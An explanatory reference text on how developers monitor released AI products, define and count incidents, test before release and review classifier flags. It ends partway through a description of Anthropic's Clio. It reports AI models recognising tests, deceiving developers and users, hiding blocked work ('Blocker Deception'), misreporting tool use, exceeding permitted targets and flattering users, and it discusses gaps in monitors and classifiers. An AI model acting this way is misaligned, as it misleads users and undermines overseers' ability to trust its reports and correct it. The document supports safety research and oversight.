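# Monitoring released AI products and responding to incidents

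## What counts as an incident in a released AI product

A released AI product is software that a company built around an AI model and opened to the public or paying customers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. Others write computer code, handle customer complaints or generate images. Once outsiders use a product, problems appear that the company's tests did not reveal. The company then has to find out what happened and decide whether to repair the product, switch part of it off, warn people or do nothing.

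For the company that develops an AI product, an incident is an event in which the product causes harm, could have caused harm but did not (a near miss), or fails badly enough that the company must act. Laws and public databases define these terms differently, and their definitions determine which events enter an official record rather than staying inside the company.

### The parts of a product

An AI product has at least five parts besides the model, the trained network that produces the answers. Any of them can fail while the rest work normally, but people tend to blame every fault on the model. Developers can change some parts faster than others. The times below are rough and vary between companies.

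| Part | What it does | How it can fail alone | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the answers | Invents a court case in reply to an ordinary legal question | Weeks or months to retrain; far less to restore an earlier version |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before every conversation | A careless line makes the chatbot raise the same irrelevant topic with everyone | Minutes to hours |
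| Harness | Manages the model's context, tools and settings | Drops the first half of a long conversation, so a sound model answers the wrong question | Hours to days |
| Classifiers | Label inputs or outputs, for example as allowed or forbidden | Block a nurse's question about overdoses, or let a forbidden request through | Minutes to adjust a threshold; days or more to retrain |
| Servers | Run the model and store data | Go down, or show one customer another's conversation | Minutes to reroute traffic; longer for a deep fault |
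| User accounts | Identify users and set their permissions | A thief takes over an account, or a banned user returns under a new name | Seconds for one account; much longer for a network of them |

Users see only the answer, so the same complaint can have several causes. If customers report that a coding assistant has become stupid, the developer may have released a weaker model. Or it may have shortened the record that the harness keeps of each session, in which case restoring the old model would not help. The quickest fix may also be in a different part of the product from the fault. For example, a developer can discourage a model's unwanted behavior by adding a line to the system prompt today and retrain the model later.

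The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts interfaces, tools, data, human operators and workflows as parts of an AI system when they matter to the event. One of its examples is a chatbot with authority to alter account credentials, where the harm depends as much on that permission as on the model.

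### Four definitions

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still found that some definitions require actual harm while others also include potential harm.

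The AI Incident Database has the broadest of the four main definitions. It covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. An event in which a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. Editors also normally reject security demonstrations that hurt nobody, routine downtime and general criticism of a product.

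The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm from deliberate misuse also counts. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both terms and sets out a common reporting form.

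European law defines only a graver term. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

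The EU AI Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of incidents or malfunctions, including a significant drop in accuracy and temporary downtime, but a provider has to report one only if a listed harm follows. The draft covers high-risk systems, such as certain recruitment and credit-scoring tools. A separate article of the Act covers general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk.

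*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower still. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and it lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training). The second is death or injury from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has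 since adopted California's definition.

| Source of the definition | Term | Does it require actual harm? | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | AI incident | No | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| OECD | AI incident | Yes | Go under "AI hazard" |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Excluded |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, in three of the four kinds | Excluded, apart from dangerous deception of the developer |

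The dispute over near misses is partly about workload. The European Commission defends a narrow reading of "serious", arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action from them. Language models make mistakes constantly, and almost any mistake could conceivably have hurt someone. But a near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

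Both arguments are sound, but for different readers. A regulator with a small staff needs a filter, while a developer needs to know about near misses, because the faulty part is still running. The developer also needs to know about events that the AI Incident Database leaves out because a safeguard worked. If a classifier stops a dangerous answer, nobody has come close to injury, but the developer has learned that the model would have given the answer and that only the classifier prevented it.

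Older European product laws define "incident" in a way that is closer to developers' everyday use. As the European Commission notes, the Medical Device Regulation counts any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and the cybersecurity directive NIS 2 includes events that compromise the availability of a service. On-call engineers would call an outage affecting a million subscribers an incident even if nobody was injured, but the AI Incident Database would normally leave it out.

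### Misuse, probing, quality failure and criticism

To decide what to do about an incident, a developer needs to know how it arose. Four categories of cause cover most cases.

*Misuse* is using a product to harm others or break its rules. It can happen without anyone defeating a safeguard, as when a fraudster clones a voice for a telephone scam using a tool that works as designed. *Adversarial probing* is a deliberate attempt, whatever the motive, to make a product behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. Researchers do it as well as criminals. One common method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message and the model wrongly follows them. A *quality failure* is a wrong, degraded or harmful response to ordinary use. *Public criticism* is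 objection to a product that works as its developer intended.

These categories overlap. A student who jailbreaks an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate is probing the product to misuse it, so the developer needs to fix the vulnerability and ban the user. Atherton and McGregor likewise treat misuse, failure and security as perspectives that can apply to the same event.

The EU AI Act also uses "misuse" in a wider sense. Its term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes innocent use outside the intended purpose, such as asking a general chatbot to set the dose of a medicine. Developers could anticipate much of this, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

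### Tay

The first widely known incident of this kind involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016, years before ChatGPT. Tay posted on Twitter in the manner of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who wrote to it. Microsoft had expected some trouble, so Tay gave safe stock answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police.

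Users soon began sending Tay racist and sexist messages, and it began posting its own. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay "repeat after me", which made it repeat their words. Others did not come from this command. For example, when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft deleted posts and then suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

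Microsoft apologised on 25 March. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot got stuck in a loop and sent the same message to more than 200,000 followers several times a second until Microsoft took it down again.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", which would make Tay a case of adversarial probing. The repeated slogans fit that description, and some of the users were also committing misuse, because they turned the bot's abuse on other people. But the attack did not require skill, because Tay learned from strangers in public and repeated their words on command. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy found Tay's conduct understandable, given that Microsoft had not equipped it to recognise inappropriate behaviour. Denying the Holocaust in answer to a direct question was a quality failure regardless of the questioner's intent. The first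 release is best described as adversarial probing that exposed a design fault. The accidental relaunch involved no attacker and was an operating error by Microsoft.

The OECD's formal definition could cover Tay, since Perset and Aranda list hate speech among the intangible harms that count as breaches of fundamental rights, but California's clearly would not.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot into describing how to make a bomb and posts a screenshot, but nobody builds one. The AI Incident Database would normally classify this as an "issue", meaning a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The OECD would call it a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, and neither the European nor the Californian definition would apply. For the developer, the classification depends on facts that a screenshot cannot establish: whether it is genuine, whether the jailbreak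 can be repeated, whether the instructions would work, and whether they are already available in a library. California SB 53 similarly excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. If the jailbreak is repeatable and the answer dangerous, the developer has a near miss and little time to respond, because everyone who saw the post can copy the wording. If the screenshot only shows the chatbot swearing, logging it is probably enough.

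A model that flatters its users is harder to spot because the users are pleased, which also makes their ratings poor evidence of quality. Someone whose business plan a chatbot has praised may discover the plan's faults only after spending the money. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider has stated. By that standard, a developer that promises honest advice and delivers flattery has a quality failure, even if users like the result. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this kind of fault. Adults may reasonably choose a chatbot with an encouraging tone, but that does not excuse a model that changes its judgement of a contract or a symptom to please them.

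If a developer retires an old model or makes its chatbot less warm, thousands of people may protest. When the product works as the developer intended, these protests are public criticism and there is nothing to repair, unless the change harmed someone. The OECD definition covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, and it includes psychological harm. The change was therefore an incident if it injured people who had come to depend on the old behaviour. A developer has to check the complaints for reports of harm before treating them as a matter of taste.

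### What public counts measure

Public databases disagree about numbers as well as definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two averages, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day, without explaining the difference. Over a year, that would be about 3,650 or 11,000 entries. Both averages combine actual and potential harm and include self-driving cars and facial recognition, so neither measures how often released chatbots fail.

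The monitor's totals track attention because it finds incidents through news coverage. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which roughly 1,000 concern AI. Language models then sort those events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A harm that no journalist covers is never counted. A chatbot's bad medical advice to one person will rarely make the news, while an embarrassing answer from a famous product may do so within hours. The system gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted more than once. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries. Until it finishes, totals from before and after that date can't be safely compared. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor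 probably captures only a subset of what happens.

Archives that rely on people to send in reports also miss incidents that nobody submits. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to grade the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, so it covers only submitted cases. Public reports can contain too little detail to show whether anyone was harmed. In one set of 100 labelled cases, the AI Incident Database records harm in 41, a near miss in 15 and "unclear/unknown" in 44.

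Even with perfect reporting, it would be unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model causes to many people. For example, one bad update to a popular chatbot could be counted as one incident or as a hundred thousand.

A rising total in an incident database may reflect more harm, more users, more reporters or a change of method. Telling these apart requires knowing how often people used each product and how often it failed, and developers hold most of that information. These databases are more useful as catalogues of how products go wrong.

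### Exposure

To decide how urgently to act, a developer needs to estimate what is at stake. Safety law usually starts from risk, which the EU AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a product already in use, it helps to split the probability into three quantities: how likely a failure is, how many people it affects and how long it lasts. The developer's exposure combines these three with the harm and cost of each failure.

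The expected number of failures is

failures = *p* × *n* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that one conversation goes wrong, *n* the number of conversations a day and *t* the number of days until the developer fixes the fault. Take a fault that strikes once in 100,000 conversations, in a product that handles 10 million a day. It produces 100 failures a day. If the developer needs ten days to notice and repair it, the total is 1,000; if it needs six hours, the total is 25. Had the developer begun with a staged rollout to 1 per cent of users, the fault would have struck about once a day.

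The formula counts all failures equally, though 25 answers that encourage suicide matter more than a million clumsy sentences. The failure rate *p* can also jump within an hour of someone publishing a jailbreak, as more people try it. Tay had a high *p* and posted about 6,000 times an hour on average, and Microsoft limited the damage mainly by cutting the time *t*. Before release, a developer can only estimate *p* from tests, and a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

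## What testing before release can and cannot show

Developers test an AI product in several ways before releasing it to everyone. Each method exposes the product to different people and requests, so each catches different failures. Some of the methods below are small releases, in which real customers use the new version, but too few for a fault to do much damage.

| Measure | How it works | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
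|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | The developer runs a fixed set of prompts or tasks and scores the results | Known faults; a lower score than the last version's | Faults for which nobody wrote a test |
| Red teaming | Employees (internal) or outside specialists (external) attack the product | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, dangerous expert advice | Attacks that did not occur to the team |
| Staff use | Employees do their own work with the new version | Broken tools, bad habits in long tasks | Trouble that affects people unlike the staff, such as children |
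| Opt-in testing | Volunteers try an early version | Unplanned uses, confusing design | Problems of less skilled or less patient users |
| Shadow deployment | The new version answers copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers | Crashes, slow answers, changed answers to real questions | How people react to the new answers |
| A/B test | Randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one | Changes in averages, such as ratings | Rare harms, and faults that users like |
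| Canary deployment | A small share of live traffic goes to the new version while engineers compare error rates | Outages and common faults | Rare or slow-acting harm |
| Staged rollout | Access widens in steps, with a check before each | Faults that appear only with more, and more varied, users | Harm that takes longer than a step to appear |
| Vetted access | Only approved users get the product or its riskiest abilities | Faults in expert use, with less risk of misuse | What the general public will do |

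Evaluations are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same ones on every version. Developers base some of them on incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the product's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

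Outside testers bring skills that the developer's staff may lack, and they have less reason to want the launch to go ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and risks, includes alignment evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation.

Staff use can reveal problems that evaluations miss. OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026), a post on the safety of models that work unattended for long periods, describes one such model, which a limited group of employees used under monitoring. It misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access. The company then built new evaluations from the failures, and improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI argues that an evaluation is most useful when it matches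 the mix and length of real tasks.

A/B tests detect common changes well but rare ones poorly. Suppose each version handles 100,000 conversations, and the old one causes five serious failures and the new one ten. Even if the two versions were equally safe, chance alone would divide 15 failures at least that unevenly about 30 per cent of the time. A comparison based on users' ratings will also favour the more flattering version.

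A canary deployment has the same difficulty. If a product handles 10 million conversations a day, a 1 per cent canary covers 100,000 of them, and a fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing on the first day. When it appears, somebody still has to notice it.

Developers need a rule for when to widen access. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, recommend setting thresholds for each stage in advance. They treat those thresholds as provisional and give the most weight to feedback from late stages and after release. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. A rollout of a few days can reveal an outage but not a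 harm that builds up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

### Can good testing replace monitoring?

Monitoring costs money and can intrude on users' privacy, so a developer would have good reasons to drop it if testing were enough. The argument that testing is enough needs four premises:

1. The tests cover what people will use the product for.
2. After release the product runs in the same surroundings as in the tests, with the same instructions, tools and data.
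3. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
4. The tests are large enough to reveal every failure that matters.

If all of this were true, and the developer fixed every problem the tests revealed, there would be nothing left to find by monitoring. A program with one narrow task can come close to this. Jönsson and colleagues note that organisations can usually predict what conventional software will do once they have specified the requirements, but they have to try AI to find out what it will do.

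People put a general-purpose chatbot to uses that its developer did not plan, and the mix of uses changes even when the product stays the same. A chatbot launched in November will receive different questions when tax returns are due. The developer can add tests for each new use, but it first has to discover that use by watching the product or listening to its users.

A released model's surroundings also change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those periods, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the variation.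 Whatever the cause, a developer that tested the model only once, before launch, would have missed it.

It has become harder to assume that models behave normally in tests, because they may be able to tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to identify which came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real use. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

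A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being under evaluation. Such remarks appeared in 27 per cent of runs in a set of tests for scheming, and in about 0.02 per cent of real conversations. According to the researchers' automated graders, this awareness also affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in realistic simulations. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. It is less certain how much their good behaviour depends on this, but a developer can't assume that the effect is zero.

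### The arithmetic of rare events

The remaining premise is about size, and simple arithmetic is enough to test it. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no failures. Let *p* be the true chance that one conversation fails. If the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. That value is about 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call it the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates it well.

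A product with 10 million conversations a day reaches a billion in 100 days. At a rate of 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, those billion conversations would contain 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion test conversations without a failure, as many as the product handles in 300 days.

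The calculation also assumes that the grader, whether a person or a model, detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Small tests show much less, because a model that fails in none of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

Red teaming depends less on the number of conversations tested. A specialist who tests dangerous subjects directly may find in an afternoon a fault that 100,000 random conversations would miss. The developer can then repair the fault but still won't know how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

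The bound also depends on the test conversations being a random sample of real use. If engineers wrote all 100,000 prompts, the result applies to prompts like theirs and may not hold for those of a frightened patient or a bored teenager.

### Replaying real traffic

Shadow deployment meets this assumption directly, because the new version receives real requests as they arrive. Deployment simulation does something similar with stored conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the procedure:

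1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs.
4. Treat those rates as a forecast, and check them after release by making the same measurements on real traffic.

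OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

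The simulation also did better than OpenAI's conventional tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Of the 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the conventional tests in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as a much cruder method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to foresee these larger changes, but they cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

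The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

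Products that act through tools are the hardest to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers instead had a second model generate the tools' responses. When the second model had little information, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

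Simulation makes the tests more like real use, but it can still miss rare faults. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. The sample also reflects what people asked the old model. Each conversation continues from the old model's replies, so the test may miss faults that build up through the new model's own replies. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

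Outsiders can use only a weaker form of the method, because developers keep their traffic private. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before launching GPT-6 Astra and still added monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

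### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

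Testing supports this kind of decision best, because repeated deception in a test is a failure the developer has already seen, whereas a clean test may have missed failures. The test may still exaggerate how often the model would deceive in ordinary use. If the model never launches, nobody can check this, because there is no real traffic to compare with the forecast.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The developer knows the model best, but it also loses revenue by withholding it, so it has a motive to interpret doubtful results favorably. OpenAI resisted that motive here, but Jackson objects that the public should not have to rely on a company to do so.

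### Releasing GPT-6.2 with a known fault

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, after finding a fault in both. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, a user might ask for the total sales of twelve shops and receive a confident figure that covers only eleven because one file was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

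OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a company that builds a product on GPT-6.2 would have to write and test its own.

Testing also led OpenAI to make a change before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts from the system card that OpenAI found the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Alignment scores held steady, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since a model can recognise a test and behave no differently. Still, the equal scores are weaker evidence of equal behaviour than they would be if both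 models recognised tests equally often.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers saw the models get stuck in loops, stop before finishing a task or give confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints, and any praise, may not apply to the version the public received.

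## How developers watch a product in use

Developers learn about faults that their tests missed through software that inspects the product's conversations and through people who complain, ask for help or publish what they have found.

### The path of one conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a program that tries common passwords on a company's network. A thief could send the same message as a security consultant hired to test the network.

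First, a classifier checks the request and often the reply. Developers use small, fast models as classifiers because the user is waiting. Some detect forbidden content, and others detect signs that the user is in danger. The product can then block the exchange, allow it, or allow it and flag it.

Sidhu and colleagues write that slower classifiers usually examine what the fast ones have flagged. Nobody is waiting for their results, so they can use more computation and process the whole conversation. The user might have described a contract to test the network earlier in the conversation. If the classifiers instead detect a stolen staff list, the developer can still restrict the account, although the user already has the program.

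From time to time, developers run other software on the stored logs. This can reveal kinds of failure that the real-time classifiers cannot detect, including ones nobody has built a classifier for.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A request about one company's network looks ordinary, but similar requests about forty companies do not. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a case at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

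People read only a small part of what the software finds. At Anthropic, a few authorised employees review flagged conversations in a secure environment. Reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but they read slowly, and the work can be repetitive and distressing.

Investigators also need to know what the product consisted of when an incident occurred. They can't tell from a conversation log alone that a new system prompt went live an hour earlier. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend recording changes to the product and its safeguards alongside the actions of users and AI agents.

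Every layer makes mistakes, and the mistakes tend to cluster in particular subjects. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations for concern on a scale of 1 to 5. They grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's average rating with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

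A missed flag doesn't mean the user got a harmful answer, since the model may have refused. The comparison also relies on the Claude model's rating being correct, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the Claude model and the classifiers share.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous messages are so rare that most alarms from even an accurate classifier will be false. Suppose 1,000 of a billion messages are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The developer passes all the flagged messages to a slower second stage, which keeps 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

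| | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 950 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| Kept by the second stage | 855 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |

The first classifier would do very well in a test with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless messages. It would raise 951 alarms, and only one would be false. In use, harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so it raises more than 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. Statisticians call the share of dangerous messages the base rate, and a developer that ignores it will badly overestimate how likely an alarm is to be correct.

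How much a developer can automate depends on how much a false alarm disrupts the user. If the product blocks every message that the first classifier flags, it refuses one harmless message in 1,000, so someone who sends 20 messages a day would get a wrongful refusal about every 50 days. That is easy to justify when the aim is to stop help with a biological weapon, but hard to justify when the aim is to stop a rude joke.

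A developer could not justify closing accounts on the same signal. If errors were random, a user who had sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Even if the developer waited for the second stage, it would ban about 12 innocent users for every dangerous one, assuming that each message came from a different account. Waiting for several flags helps less than it would if errors were random, because a classifier that misreads one Dungeons & Dragons game will probably misread the next.

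Bans therefore need human review, and the second stage determines whether the developer can employ enough reviewers. For a product that receives a billion messages a day, it leaves about 10,900 to review. If each reviewer spends five minutes on a message and reads for six hours a day, the developer needs about 150 reviewers on duty every day, compared with nearly 14,000 if they had to read everything the first classifier flagged. The estimate depends heavily on the second stage's accuracy on harmless messages. If it makes some of the same mistakes as the first classifier and keeps 10 per cent of the harmless messages it receives instead of 1 per cent, the developer needs about 1,400 reviewers.

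The two stages also miss 145 dangerous messages, 50 at the first and 95 at the second. The developer could lower its thresholds to catch more of them, but this would also produce more false alarms. Otherwise, it has to rely on people to report them.

### Problems that people report first

Monitoring software is good at counting failed requests and slow replies. One monitor at Microsoft, for instance, raises an alarm when more than 4 per cent of a service's requests fail within an hour. But a chatbot's fluent wrong answer does not count as a failed request, because the server still returned a reply.

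*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents came from Microsoft's internal database and covered June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents and 13.7 per cent of the others, and automated monitors detected the rest. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent.

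The researchers attribute the gap partly to the monitors, many of which engineers had adapted from older kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected in generative AI, compared with 74 elsewhere. Reports from people took longer to deal with, in part because a monitor's alert often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer's complaint that the answers have become strange gives an engineer much less information.

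The "people" in the 38.3 per cent figure include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may reflect how new they were. The data all come from one company, end in February 2024, and concern the reliability of cloud services more than the safety of conversations. Among the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely, about half involved slow or failing services and only 14.5 per cent involved bad output, including faulty content filters. The study supports the claim that automated monitoring of these services had large gaps, but it doesn't measure what share of dangerous chatbot replies people discover.

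Developers plan for reports from outside. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists support tickets, reporting forms, employees, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. These channels have different weaknesses:

- **Feedback buttons** connect a complaint to a particular answer. But few people may press them, and users often like flattery that harms them.
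- **Support requests** can describe what happened after the conversation, such as a lost job or a wrong dose. A support worker has to recognise that a complaint about a refund also describes an injury.
- **Social media** can expose a fault within minutes. Posts favour the funny and the shocking, and a screenshot may be fake.
- **Journalists** can find several people with the same experience and check their accounts, though usually long after the harm began.
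- **Researchers** can supply a method that engineers can repeat, but they study what interests them or what a developer will pay them to find.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected experts' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One expert warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some users may not report a problem because reporting is too much trouble or because they don't know they can. A count of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of how often a fault occurs. Complaints are still useful because once a few users have described a fault, engineers can search the logs to find out how common it is.

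### Privacy and aggregate analysis

Chatbot logs contain what users have said about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Developers restrict who may read them, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not retain their data. Such restrictions slowed Anthropic's investigation of a fall in Claude's quality in 2025. Removing names from the logs does not make them anonymous, because other details can still identify a person.

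Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, is an attempt to learn from conversations without having people read them. It works in five steps:

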